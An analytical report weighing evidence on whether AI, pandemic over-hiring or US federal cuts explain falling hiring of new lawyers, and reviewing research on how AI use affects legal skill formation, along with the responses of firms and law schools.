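Large firms usually recruited their 2025 starters during 2023, for the summer programmes of 2024. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and the fines in *Mata v. Avianca* followed in June. GPT-4 helped law students work faster but barely improved the quality of their work, and the reasoning models that later improved both didn't exist yet.

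So firms can't have cut those summer places because AI was already doing the juniors' research. They could have cut again after the summer of 2024, but they made permanent offers to nearly all their summer associates.

Despite the timing, firms could still have acted on what they expected AI to do. A firm recruiting in 2023 was choosing people who would start work in late 2025, and a partner who believed that AI would do much of a first-year's work by then had a reason to take nine students instead of ten. Some partners probably did believe this, but a firm that was confident of it would probably have cut more than one student in ten.

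If AI were the main cause, the cuts should also have deepened as the tools improved, but the evidence for that is mixed. According to ABA Journal's *Didn't get a summer associate offer?*, the median law office made seven summer offers in 2023 and six in 2024, each the lowest since 1993 at the time. In 2025 the median fell again, but total offers rose slightly. Clients bought more legal work that year, which could have hidden an effect of AI.

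### Where the jobs disappeared

The table breaks down the fall of about 2,700 jobs by employer, using the counts and percentage changes in Gray and Taylor. The causes in the last column are judgements.

| Employer | Fewer jobs than class of 2024 | Share of the fall (rounded) | Likeliest main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal government | 407 | 15% | Hiring freeze |
| Other government, including military | about 260 | 10% | Smaller class |
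| Public interest | about 475 | 18% | Funding cuts |
| Largest law firms | about 540 | 20% | Disputed |
| Other law firms | about 400 | 15% | Smaller class |
| Business | about 295 | 11% | Unclear |
| Clerkships and education | about 335 | 12% | Smaller class, normal variation |

About a third of the fall is due to politics. During the federal hiring freeze, agencies withdrew nearly all the offers they had made to students through the Honors Programs, which recruit new lawyers. The class of 2025 got 50 of these jobs, down from 317 for the class of 2024. Federal hiring as a whole fell by 37 per cent.

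Public-interest hiring fell for the first time since 2016. DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting office, had ended contracts with hundreds of non-governmental organisations, and some employers closed. Hiring of new graduates fell most in Washington, DC, where it dropped by 13.2 per cent, nearly twice the national rate. Of the 265 jobs lost there, 157 were federal.

Law firms with 500 or fewer lawyers hired about 3 per cent fewer graduates from a class that was 7 per cent smaller, so there is little sign that they wanted fewer beginners. The decline in hiring by businesses is harder to explain. Gray and Taylor think it may reflect broader structural forces, but businesses had already fallen from their usual second place among employers by the class of 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT was released. They also note that most graduates prefer to work as attorneys when they can, and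 a record share of this class did.

The largest firms are therefore the most likely place to find an effect of AI. Even if AI caused all 540 job losses there, it would account for only a fifth of the total fall.

### Why the largest firms cut back

In 2021 and 2022, law firms competed fiercely for new lawyers to handle a surge of work during the pandemic. Their median starting salary rose by a quarter between the classes of 2021 and 2023. Nikia Gray, NALP's director, told ABA Journal that this hiring had left firms overstaffed just as client demand slowed, which made them more cautious about summer associates.

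A temporary surplus of associates can cut hiring sharply. If a firm that needs 50 new associates a year hires 60 two years running, it has 20 too many. To return to its planned size the next year, it could hire only 30, even if it still needed as many associates as before.

Pandemic over-hiring fits the timing better than AI does, since summer classes began to shrink in 2024, shortly after the hiring surge. Its effect should fade as associates leave. ABA Journal reports that 20 per cent of associates left their firms in 2024. At that rate, only about 41 of every 100 surplus associates would remain after four years. If firms are still cutting summer classes in 2027 while their work grows, over-hiring will be a poor explanation.

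Firms have also turned to experienced recruits. Most planned to put lateral hires ahead of beginners through 2027, according to a December 2025 report by Citigroup and Hildebrandt Consulting that Reuters covered and Above the Law relayed. That finding doesn't explain the preference. A firm might prefer a fourth-year associate because clients refuse to pay for training, because other firms' surplus associates are easy to recruit, or because AI now does the work that first-years were hired to do. Treating the preference for lateral hires as a separate cause from AI could therefore understate AI's effect.

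Above the Law also mentions industry observers who wonder whether AI is reducing the routine work that justified large incoming classes, but considers it "far too early to call that a definitive trend".

### The contractions of 2010 and 2015

Gray and Taylor compare the recent drop in law firm hiring with two earlier ones. The first, in 2010, followed the financial crisis. The second came in 2015, years before generative AI. They write that firms rethought their hiring then because of new technology and competition from alternative legal service providers, companies that do routine legal work but are not law firms.

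Judging by starting salaries, the current drop looks more like the one in 2015. The median at law firms fell 35 per cent, from $130,000 for the class of 2009 to $85,000 for the class of 2011. It rose from $95,000 to $100,000 between the classes of 2014 and 2015. The 3 per cent decline for the class of 2025 came mostly from a change in which firms were hiring, not from lower pay.

The growth in hiring after 2015 is a reason not to assume that the present drop is permanent. The largest firms hired 80 per cent more graduates from the class of 2024 than from the class of 2014. But this precedent is only partly reassuring, because the technology of that period mostly sorted and searched documents, whereas a language model can also write the first draft.

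Gray and Taylor, writing for NALP, say it is not yet known whether the drop is a temporary correction after several extraordinary years or the start of a structural shift driven "at least in part, by generative AI". But they expect AI and economic uncertainty to keep employers cautious about the larger classes of 2027 and 2028.

### Firms that blame AI

*AI is coming for BigLaw grads* (Robbie, 2026) reports that MinterEllison, one of Australia's largest law firms, cut its graduate intake from 104 to 72 for 2025–26, a fall of 31 per cent. Rachel Banks, the firm's chief people officer, said the intake was smaller because AI was "improving efficiency in some of the more routine work graduates traditionally start on" and because clients increasingly wanted help with complex matters.

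The Australian Financial Review, which broke the story, wrote that the cut was "partly" because of AI. beSpacific's *Minters breaks the big law silence* reproduces the passage, including Banks's remark that client demand remained strong. If AI were replacing beginners, one would expect a firm to hire fewer of them while its work held up, but Banks gave no estimate of how many of the 32 places AI had removed.

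Four competitors also cut their intakes: Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, Norton Rose Fulbright, Allens and Mallesons. They told the newspaper that AI was not the main cause and pointed to seasonal variation and earlier over-hiring. LSJ's *AI to slash graduate law jobs over next decade* reports that the firms denied AI was to blame, which is a stronger claim than they made. LawFuel's *MinterEllison Slashing Graduate Jobs* (2026) treats their reasons as excuses but offers no evidence that they are false.

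Firms benefit from both kinds of statement. Blaming AI lets them present cuts as modernisation and appear efficient to clients, while denying its role reassures the students they still want to recruit. DG Trésor, the French treasury, has warned that companies sometimes blame AI for redundancies they are making for other reasons. LSJ reports that some Australian recruiters see firms using AI to justify leaner teams.

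Another Australian example falls somewhere in between. In Lawyers Weekly's *How AI is changing the way BigLaw firms are training graduates*, Lennox, a representative of one firm, expects it to take about 64 graduates next year, down from 72. Lennox says the firm chose the number to give each graduate deeper experience and closer access to important work, but also says that graduates now spend less time on document review and first-pass research. If there is less routine work to share out, a smaller intake is one way to keep every graduate busy with something worthwhile. In that case, AI would have contributed to the cut even though the stated reason was training.

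Australian firms draw different conclusions from AI. Robbie reports that Sam Nickless, chief executive of Gilbert + Tobin, considers it a priority to recruit early the talented graduates of an "AI-native" world.

In the United States, neither ABA Journal nor Above the Law quotes a firm that blames AI for its smaller classes. LawFuel's headline about big firms hiring engineers while cutting junior lawyers doesn't show that one led to the other.

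### Britain's missing paralegal adverts

British job listings look much more alarming. The Global Recruiter's *AI Reduces Entry-Level Legal Hiring* (2026) reports that adverts on the job site Adzuna for paralegals, who do legal work without being qualified lawyers, had fallen 61 per cent since August 2023. In the latest year, paralegal adverts fell about 21 per cent on each of Adzuna, Reed and LinkedIn, while vacancies across the economy fell 7.1 per cent. Meanwhile, the number of practising solicitors in England and Wales rose 3.1 per cent to a record 176,440.

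GenieAI, which produced the analysis and attributes the fall to AI, sells legal AI and so has an interest in that conclusion. The figures are for job adverts, not people hired, and employers may advertise less because fewer paralegals are leaving or because they recruit in other ways. The 61 per cent figure also comes from a single site, which may have lost customers to competitors.

The contrast with solicitors is weaker than it looks, because it compares new vacancies with the total number of solicitors. That total includes people who qualified decades ago, so it could keep growing for years after firms had begun to hire fewer beginners.

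The timing also counts against AI as the main cause. If listings on Adzuna fell by 61 per cent in total and by 21 per cent in the last year, they must already have fallen by about half before that year began. They were falling faster per year then, when legal AI was less capable and fewer lawyers used it. The 41 per cent fall in adverts for legal secretaries since 2023 fits an AI explanation better, because nearly all of it came in the latest year.

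### Studies of young workers in all occupations

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most detailed American evidence. It uses records from the payroll company ADP to follow a fixed set of firms that together employed 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups, from least to most exposed, by how many of their tasks a language model could take over.

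Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 11 per cent after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. In the other three groups it grew by about 10 per cent. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81). The gap had been 15 per cent in July 2025. There was no comparable gap among older workers. Employers created the gap by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing them.

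That pattern resembles what large law firms have done, but the study doesn't report results for lawyers alone. Lawyers are in the second most exposed group, along with financial analysts and many kinds of manager, while paralegals and legal secretaries are in the most exposed. The charts of single occupations include software developers and customer service agents.

The headline age group, 22 to 25, also leaves out most junior associates, because an American who goes straight through college and law school graduates at about 25. Among workers aged 26 to 30, employment in the exposure group that includes lawyers grew about 6 percentage points less than in the least exposed jobs. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, the gap was 14.5 points. The 19 per cent figure is probably a better guide to the prospects of a young paralegal than to those of a junior associate.

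Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several other explanations for the gap between the most and least exposed jobs. The gap barely changed when they accounted for occupations' sensitivity to interest rates, although their measure of that sensitivity may suit manufacturing better than office work. It also remained when they left out technology firms or accounted for remote work. But it fell from 18 points to 9 when they accounted for the share of college graduates in each occupation.

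In occupations where at least 70 per cent of workers had degrees, employment of young people fell overall, and the jobs more exposed to AI did only slightly worse than the rest. This matters a good deal for law, where almost everyone has a degree. Something other than AI may have hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Or education may be part of how AI reduces their employment, because language models are best at the written, standardised knowledge that schools teach.

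There are two further reasons for caution. First, the most exposed occupations had boomed early in the pandemic and were already losing ground before ChatGPT, although they kept falling after returning to their earlier position. Second, between 2022 and 2024, the gap was only 2 points in a national census survey but 13 in the ADP data. For the sector that includes professional services such as law, however, the two sources agreed closely, at 21 and 23 points.

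In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the results, Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they can't yet say for certain whether AI caused the changes. But they think it may be playing a meaningful role, partly because the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked.

France shows a similar but milder pattern. In *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026), the Banque de France reported that since late 2022 firms had cut permanent hiring of young people more in occupations exposed to AI than in others. It could not discern a fall in total headcount. Genre and Parpais report on an earlier survey by the bank of some 7,000 firms. By early 2026, two-thirds of firms with 20 or more employees were using generative AI, mainly in support functions, and firms expected it to reduce employment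 moderately over the next three years. Those expectations could already be affecting whom they hire.

Canada is the main counterexample. Statistics Canada found in November 2026 that employers had also hired fewer young people for jobs with little exposure to AI, and it saw no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring substantially. Its earlier study, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, whether or not AI could do much of the work.

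These findings cover broad groups of occupations in the two countries, so they don't show what is happening to junior lawyers. But the Canadian results show why a fall in youth hiring is, on its own, weak evidence that AI is the cause, since AI can't easily explain a fall in jobs it barely affects.

### Data that could separate the causes

The most useful comparison would be between similar firms that adopted AI at different times. Suppose ten firms gave their lawyers a good AI research tool in 2024 and ten others waited until 2026. Suppose also that hiring of new lawyers fell from 500 to 400 in the early group and from 500 to 460 in the late group. A slow economy or a surplus of lawyers from the pandemic would have affected both groups, so the early group's extra drop of 60 would be an estimate of AI's effect. This estimate is valid only if hiring in the two groups had followed the same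 trend before 2024.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues couldn't do this because ADP's records hide the names of the firms. They compared states instead, using data on how much people in each state used Anthropic's Claude. Young workers' employment in the jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 19 per cent in the states that used Claude most, and fell least in the states where use was just emerging. This suggests that AI played a part, but technology companies in the states with the heaviest use may also have been cutting back for other reasons.

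Even with firms' names, the comparison could mislead for several reasons that Brynjolfsson and colleagues list for such studies. Firms choose when to adopt AI, and demanding clients might push a firm both to buy it early and to hire fewer beginners. A licence doesn't show how much lawyers use the tool. A firm may also cut hiring before it adopts AI because it expects to need fewer people later. And if early adopters win work from slower firms, the slower firms may hire fewer beginners too, which would make AI's effect look smaller than it is.

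Comparing practice areas within a firm would remove some of these problems, because over-hiring and a weak economy should affect the whole firm. The comparison would need figures on how many beginners joined each practice group, when the group started using AI and how its juniors spent their hours. Firms have most of this information but little reason to publish it.

Researchers would also have to decide in advance which areas of law they expect AI to affect most, and predictions conflict. Laina Chan, a barrister who runs an Australian legal AI company, told LSJ that due diligence, discovery and high-volume commercial advice were most at risk. But according to an American study cited in LSJ, corporate law, which includes a lot of due diligence, is probably the safest area for juniors.

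Simple hiring counts will also become more informative. Firms recruited most of the class of 2026 in 2024, so its employment results will mainly reflect decisions made before today's best AI tools existed. The class of 2028, which many firms began recruiting by early 2026, is the first they chose with capable legal AI already in their offices. The number of summer associates firms hire from that class should be known well before NALP counts its jobs in March 2029.

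## Do new lawyers still learn when AI does the first pass?

In the short run, they can. Researchers in Minnesota let law students use AI for their first pass at a legal problem, and the students later reasoned about it without AI at least as well as classmates who hadn't used AI at all. But the experiment lasted about three hours, and nobody seems to have measured what happens to lawyers who work this way for years.

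### What routine work teaches

Searching statutes for a firm also trains junior associates. They read hundreds of provisions and cases, misread some, and a partner corrects them. After a few years, they can tell a strong argument from a weak one. If AI does the reading, the firm still gets its table of statutes, but its associates may not develop that judgment.

The Minnesota researchers share this worry. They warn, in a passage quoted in Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, that new lawyers who delegate to AI may never learn "to sit with a hard question" or "to recognize when doctrine is uncertain and when it is settled". An article by the Indian law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas makes a similar point about reading difficult judgments and not just their summaries. Reading the full judgment teaches beginners which parts of a court's reasoning bind later courts and which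 are only remarks in passing.

These claims come from experience, and there is little direct evidence of how much young lawyers ever learned from routine work, but research on learning in general gives some guidance. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes what psychologists call desirable difficulties. People often remember more when practice feels hard, because they have to recall things and notice and correct their own mistakes. Easier practice produces better work at the time but often less lasting skill.

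By that standard, the associate learns a lot from the first few states in the repossession survey, while working out what the question means and where to look for the answer. By the fortieth state, much of the work is copying. Document review probably teaches less per hour, since someone who marks an email as irrelevant rarely hears whether that was right.

How much the associate learns also depends on how they use the time saved. In the earlier example, an associate with AI could finish nearly five surveys in the time one used to take. If checking an AI survey teaches at least 21 per cent as much as doing one by hand, the associate learns at least as much per hour, and from more varied problems, provided the firm has enough surveys to hand out.

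Older technology mostly took over simpler mental work, and schools responded by teaching harder skills. Fan points out that learners now hand over the harder work too. In 574,740 student conversations that Anthropic analysed, students delegated creating and analysing far more often than simpler kinds of thinking. In nearly half the exchanges, the student gave an instruction and received an answer, with little other engagement.

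Economists, including Ide and the pair Garicano and Rayo, have built models in which automating entry-level tasks stops juniors from learning skills that are hard to teach any other way. These models show that this could happen, but we need experiments to find out whether it does.

### The Minnesota trial

Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz, all professors at the University of Minnesota Law School, released *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning* in April 2026. The earlier trials by Choi and colleagues and Schwarcz and colleagues graded work that students did with AI. Their trial also tested what students could do once they no longer had AI.

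The researchers preregistered a prediction that students who used AI at the start would do worse once they lost it. In the American Arbitration Association podcast *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz explains that studies outside law had suggested people engage less carefully with material when AI helps them.

About 100 second- and third-year students took part in autumn 2025 and could earn money for doing well. Each played an associate whose partner wanted a memo on servitudes on personal property, which are restrictions that follow an object from one owner to the next. For example, the seller of a painting might forbid its export and try to enforce that ban against a later buyer. The students got five sources totaling 12 pages and fewer than 5,000 words.

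A randomly chosen half of the participants wrote this first memo with Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the best models available at the time. The researchers told them to upload the sources, ask for a synthesis of the rule, check the answer against the sources, and ask follow-up questions about anything unclear. The other half read the sources and wrote the memo without AI. Both groups then did three more tasks.

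| Task | Time limit | Who used AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a memo stating the rule | 75 minutes | AI group | AI group scored 60% higher |
| Answer six closed-book questions | 10 minutes | Nobody | Averages of 3.86 and 3.88 correct |
| Apply the rule to a client's facts | 60 minutes | Nobody | AI group scored 24% higher |
| Revise the second memo | 20 minutes | Everyone | Weak memos improved, strong ones got worse |

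Most of these figures come from *The evidence underneath* (2026), a synthesis of research on AI and education. *Research Insights*, the University of Minnesota Law School's own account, reports a 50 to 70 per cent improvement in the first memo.

That improvement was 1.20 standard deviations, which is very large for an experiment of this kind. The average student without AI wrote a memo at the 25th percentile for quality, and the average student with AI wrote one at the 71st. The gain in speed was much smaller. The students without AI took 69.46 minutes on average, and a reader's comment on Leiter Reports' *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (2026) gives 61 minutes for the AI group. The AI group probably saved so little time because they still had to check sources, and that checking may be why they learned as much as the students without AI.

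The two groups scored almost the same on the closed-book test, differing by 0.02 of a question. If AI had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than nine times in ten. But a test of six questions with about 50 students in each group can miss a modest effect. Assuming students' scores had a standard deviation of 1.3 questions, the result is compatible with a true gap of about half a question in either direction.

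### Better understanding or better notes?

The results of the third task contradicted the researchers' prediction. Students who had used AI earlier wrote better memos applying the rule to the client's facts, even though nobody had AI for that task. The advantage disappeared when the researchers controlled for the quality of the first memo. So AI seems to have helped students state the rule better, which then helped them apply it.

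Schwarcz concludes that the AI group understood the law better. In Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*, he says that using AI well "can also make you a better lawyer". On the podcast, he suggests that using AI could help junior associates in oral arguments and client meetings, where they can't consult it.

A less flattering explanation is that the AI group had better notes, which AI had helped to write. According to Midwest Frontier AI, students could look at their own first memo while they wrote the second. On the closed-book test, when nobody had notes, the groups did equally well, which fits the idea that the AI group knew no more law.

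The trial can't settle this, because six multiple-choice questions may not measure how well someone understands how a rule's parts fit together. The difference hardly matters for most office work, since an associate can keep the notes. It matters a good deal in front of a judge, and for that setting the trial supports only the weaker claim that AI did no detectable harm.

A reader of Leiter Reports objected that 75 minutes was too short for students without AI to absorb the materials properly and write a memo, so the trial had compared AI-assisted reading with rushed reading. One of the researchers replied that they had tested the limit beforehand, and that an average of 69.46 minutes showed the students had enough time. An average so close to the limit could also mean that many ran out of time. Still, reading the whole packet once at 200 words a minute takes about 25 minutes, which leaves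 50 for a memo of around 750 words. That is tight but not absurd, and associates often work under similar pressure.

### Why strong memos got worse

AI made the memos more alike in quality, though the stronger students generally stayed ahead. The lowest-scoring memo gained 1.91 points and the highest lost 8.08, according to *The evidence underneath*. The researchers had expected AI to improve everyone's second memo and to help the weakest students most.

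Schwarcz admits that his explanation is speculation. By then the students had been working for well over two hours and had only 20 minutes left. When a model revises a careful paragraph, it may change a few words and make a precise statement vague or the memo repetitive. The writer can easily miss the change because they know what the paragraph was supposed to mean. Weak memos were less precise to begin with, so these changes may have hurt them less.

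Part of the pattern may be luck in grading. No grader is perfectly consistent, so some of the top scores were lucky, and those memos would tend to score lower the second time even if nobody had changed a word. Luck alone should raise the bottom scores about as much as it lowers the top ones, but the top scores fell four times as much as the bottom ones rose, which suggests that some of the top memos really did get worse. Because everyone revised with AI, though, we don't know how well equally tired students would have revised by hand.

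GPT-4 had also helped weaker students and hurt some stronger ones, but in the next trial, o1-preview and Vincent helped strong students too. Schwarcz therefore suspects that the harm this time came more from last-minute revision than from the model. The models of late 2026 are well ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro and may do less damage to a good draft, but their changes may also be harder to spot.

### What three hours can't show

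The trial measured whether students learned one rule. Firms also need associates who can work out a rule from unfamiliar sources, and the trial didn't test whether using AI for that task made students better or worse at doing it on their own. A follow-up could give both groups a new packet on a different subject, without AI, and compare the quality of their memos.

Schwarcz considers this the biggest risk. He expects his students to forget most of the tort and contract law he teaches them, and cares more that they learn how to learn law. He says there are still no data on how AI affects that ability over the long term, so he bans AI for his first-year students. The trial's participants had all finished their first year, so they knew how to read a case before they used AI to do it. Future students may start using AI before they have learned how.

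The task was also more structured than an associate's usual work. Students didn't have to find the sources, and the researchers divided the job into steps and explained how to use the AI at the first one. In a reply on Leiter Reports, one of the researchers acknowledged that this structure was "quite artificial" and may help explain why AI improved later reasoning. An associate working late might just paste the partner's email into the AI, ask for the memo and send it on.

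A reader of the blog also pointed out that students in the trial found a rule in the materials and applied it, but some legal work requires a lawyer to invent the framework, for example when advising a client whose problem is partly strategic and partly emotional. AI might be good at teaching students to apply a rule but poor at teaching them to invent a framework.

The benefit also depended on AI being right. Gemini hallucinated no more than the students did on this small packet, so the students were working from mostly sound notes. Shaw and Nave (2026) tested what happens when AI is wrong, in three experiments with 1,372 people who could consult it on reasoning puzzles. As *The evidence underneath* reports, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when the AI was right but fell by 15 when it was wrong, and people became more confident even after its errors. An associate who builds a second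 memo on a wrong first one could learn the wrong rule.

### Why software engineers learned less

Experiments in other fields have often had worse results. Shen and Tamkin (2026), whose study Fan reviews, asked professional software engineers to learn an unfamiliar library, a collection of ready-made code. Those with AI didn't finish significantly faster, and they scored 17 per cent lower on a quiz afterwards. The gap was 0.738 of a standard deviation, which, if scores followed a bell curve, puts the average engineer with AI at about the 23rd percentile of those without it.

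The closest equivalent in Minnesota is the closed-book test, which showed no gap. The most likely explanation for the difference is how people used the AI. The law students were told to check its answer against the sources, while the engineers could use it as they liked. Screen recordings showed that engineers who stayed mentally engaged still tended to learn, while those who delegated tended to learn less. The engineers chose their own approach, though, so the ones who delegated may have been less motivated to begin with.

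A trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025) is more convincing on this point because it randomly assigned the kind of AI each learner got. Among about 1,000 high-school students, those with an ordinary GPT-4 tutor did 48 per cent better on maths practice but 17 per cent worse on a later exam without it. Those with a version that offered hints and withheld solutions did 127 per cent better in practice and showed no detectable loss on the exam.

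AI can also help people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave some of their 211 participants an AI assistant, and that group scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than the others on a supervised test taken without it. Most of the gain remained a week later. It came mainly from people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains when they had to work alone.

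Timing may also explain some of the differences. The Minnesota students answered questions in the same session in which they read the materials. Barcaui (2025) gave 120 people a surprise test 45 days after they studied, and those with unrestricted use of a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who studied traditionally. A similar gap could appear among law students later, even if a same-day test found none.

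The evidence on effects over years comes from people who chose how much to use AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 competitive programmers on a practice site from 2018 to 2025. Ordinary users who showed signs of relying more heavily on AI tended to improve more slowly, but this pattern did not appear among those who had qualified for elite contests. The study's explanation is that the elite programmers used AI to add to their practice, while others used it to replace practice. A law firm can't easily tell from an associate's memos which way they use AI, because both uses can produce the same work.

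Self-selection is hard to rule out even in a short experiment. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, people who asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't asked. Those who asked may already have been worse at puzzles.

Associates' impressions aren't conclusive evidence of whether they are learning, either. In the 2025 trial, law students rated AI as equally helpful on all six tasks, though it brought no measurable benefit on one of them, drafting a nondisclosure agreement.

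A common suggestion is that beginners should write the first draft themselves and use AI afterwards. The Minnesota students did this with their second memo, but they used AI to revise it, and the best students made theirs worse. Using AI to find problems and then fixing them by hand is different. In an experiment with 968 people by Kumar and colleagues (2026), learners practising empathic conversation improved by nearly one standard deviation on most measures when AI assessed and coached them. Such feedback has to be specific, since Alsaiari and colleagues (2026) found that students had about three times the odds of revising their work when AI feedback specified what to change as when it only prompted them to reflect.

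## What are firms and law schools changing for new lawyers?

Some large firms now give new lawyers time during work hours to learn AI. Several law schools require students to learn it, and a few also bar its use in parts of the first year. These changes could protect young lawyers' training, but they would do little for graduates who can't find a job.

### Working time to learn AI

The best-documented programme, TrAIlblazers, began in late 2025 at Ropes & Gray, a Boston-based firm with more than 1,500 lawyers. First-year associates can spend 20 per cent of their billable time, about 400 hours a year, learning AI tools, according to Ropes & Gray's *Amy Ross and Megan Baca Discuss How AI Is Changing Law Firm* (2025). (A fifth of the firm's 1,900-hour target is 380 hours.) LawFuel reports that the hours count towards the target but the firm doesn't charge clients for them. Without that credit,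 associates would have to learn the tools on top of a full billable workload.

Ropes & Gray's *In Reuters, Jane Rogers and Amy Ross Discuss Launch of TrAIlblazers* (2025) describes training, simulations and hands-on experiments. Associates also evaluate new tools and write prompts for client projects, according to the Law Society Gazette.

The allowance may cost the firm less than it seems. At the $600 rate in the earlier example, and with clients paying the usual 85.6 per cent, 400 hours would bring in about $205,000. But the firm loses that money only if it had client work to fill those hours. In the same example, AI cut a junior's work by about 16 per cent, or 304 hours a year. An associate with that much free time would give up only 96 hours of client work, worth about $49,000.

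In that situation, the programme would also give work to some associates who might otherwise look surplus, but only for a year, because the allowance is for first-years.

Its effect on training depends on what associates do with the time. Someone who uses all 400 hours has 1,500 left for client work, which means a fifth less practice on real cases. Simulations in which a senior lawyer corrects the associate's reasoning could make up for the lost practice, but writing prompts probably couldn't. The tools may also change before the associate's third year.

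In 2026, Ropes & Gray had 25 teams of summer associates and first-years from its seven US offices compete to build AI tools for real legal work. It plans to use the results across the firm (Ropes & Gray, 2026). Amy Ross, its chief legal talent officer, thinks the summer associates "learned a lot", but that is an organiser's impression. A simple way for a firm to test this would be to give associates a research problem to solve without AI at the start of the year and a similar one at the end.

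BTI Consulting, which ran a quick survey of associates about the programme's 400 hours, reports that they "are loving it". Their enthusiasm is unsurprising, since they would otherwise have to bill those hours, and it doesn't show that they learn more. Ropes & Gray has since extended the scheme to trainees and newly qualified lawyers in Europe. Newly qualified lawyers in its London office earn £165,000, according to City AM's *Ropes & Gray offers junior lawyers 20 per cent billable credit*, so a fifth of each lawyer's time costs the firm £33,000 in salary alone.

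Karabin (2025) names Latham & Watkins as a second large firm with formal AI training for new associates. She reports that Stephen Embry, a lawyer who writes about legal technology, thinks both firms are giving up short-term revenue so that their lawyers can use the tools ethically and well. Neither firm appears to have published a measure of what its associates learned.

Firms can also improve training by hiring fewer people. One Australian firm gave this as its reason for taking about eight fewer graduates. Even if this works, those it doesn't hire will have to start their careers elsewhere.

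### The job of legal engineer

A legal engineer turns legal work into a process that an AI system can carry out and lawyers can check. For the lender's repossession survey, the engineer might define what counts as notice, instruct the system to search regulations as well as statutes, test it on ten states where the firm already knows the answers, and then decide which rows a lawyer must always read. Christopher Kercher, a trial lawyer quoted in Stanford Law School's *The Rise of Legal Engineering*, says that "choosing the tool is the easy part" and that most of the effort goes into building the workflow and assembling the context around it.

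At a company that sells legal AI, the job also involves a good deal of customer support. Legora's *Legal Engineer Associate*, an advert for a junior post in Chicago, lists duties such as helping clients try out the product, training their lawyers and designing demonstrations on tasks like contract review. The person also has to spot where the AI's output falls short, much as a junior associate does when checking a draft.

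MATR's *The New Hot Job in Law Doesn’t Require a J.D* (2026), which summarizes a New York Times story, reports that law firms, AI vendors and the legal departments of companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia are hiring legal engineers. As the headline suggests, some of them are not lawyers. Law360's *AI Boom Gives Rise To In-House Legal Engineers* describes Elliot Cobb, who came from data and analytics and helped start the legal operations team at the tractor maker John Deere. She mapped how the lawyers worked and decided where technology would help. By the time she left, she had heard that the industry was using a new term for this work.

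Only a small number of lawyers are known to have left large firms for AI companies. In the first half of 2026, 46 lawyers made that move from the 200 highest-earning US firms, and 15 of them became legal engineers. LawFuel's *Harvey Comes Calling As BigLaw Associates Trade the Billable Hour* (2026) cites these figures from the data company Firm Prospects, which recorded 15,988 moves into and out of those firms over the same period. The legal AI company Harvey hired 22 of the 46, Anthropic eight, and OpenAI and Legora five each. The lawyers who didn't become legal engineers went into research, strategy and sales-related work. The new jobs are often outside law, according to Law360 Pulse's *BigLaw Talent Flows To AI Firms, Often Beyond Legal*.

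If another 15 made the move in the second half of the year, the total would be 30 jobs, about 6 per cent of the 540 places that the largest firms cut between the classes of 2024 and 2025. The true number of legal engineers is certainly higher, because the Firm Prospects figures leave out people law firms and companies hire for their own teams. A full count would be hard to make. In *The rise of the legal engineer* (Krajelis, 2026), David Wang, Cooley's chief innovation officer, says the job title has no fixed definition, and law firms often prefer titles with "innovation" in them.

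Few of these jobs seem to be for beginners. Of the 46 lawyers who moved, 40 were associates, but associates range from first-years to lawyers about to become partners. Jana Elmore, whom Krajelis interviewed, had been a litigation associate for a decade when Legora hired her. She had no technical background, but the company needed people who knew American litigation. Even for a junior post, Legora asks for a law degree and some experience of legal work. The post pays $198,000 to $268,000, a range that includes the $225,000 to $235,000 a first-year earns at the largest firms. Legora's *Legal Engineer*, an advert for a mid-level post in New York, lists pay of $225,000 to $325,000.

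In Britain, Michael Kennedy of the law firm Addleshaw Goddard told the Law Society Gazette that such roles are an option for associates who are having second thoughts about becoming partners. Stanford's new Legal Engineering Academy, a two-week course in summer 2027, is for about 50 lawyers, executives and other leaders.

Legal engineering therefore gives trained lawyers another way to leave a firm. It could help beginners indirectly if firms hired new graduates to replace the associates who leave, but firms have lately preferred lateral hires. Legal engineering also depends on the training that AI puts at risk, since Elmore could judge an AI's litigation work only because she had spent ten years as a litigator.

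### Chicago's first year on paper

The University of Chicago Law School has made the most restrictive change for first-year students, though it also teaches them AI. For the 2026–27 academic year, it is banning laptops, tablets and phones in all nine core first-year courses. A professor can appoint a student to take notes on a computer for everyone, and the school makes exceptions for disabled students. Students take their exams in class without the internet, electronic files or apps.

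Chicago Law's ban on laptops appears to be the only one that covers the whole first year, though individual professors at many schools have similar rules, according to TaxProf Blog's *Chicago Law Bans Laptops in 1L Classes to Address AI* (2026).

The legal research and writing course takes a different approach because many students will work the summer after their first year in offices that expect them to use AI. Students write without AI throughout the year, but they also use it to do research, revise drafts and prepare for oral argument. Instructors review both the writing and the use of AI with each student.

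In later years, the device ban applies unless a professor lifts it. Students must still write a substantial research paper, and those now entering their second year will also have to answer a professor's questions about it in person. A student who let AI do the reasoning would struggle to explain why the argument works. The practice should also help students when they become associates and a partner or judge questions them about a memo.

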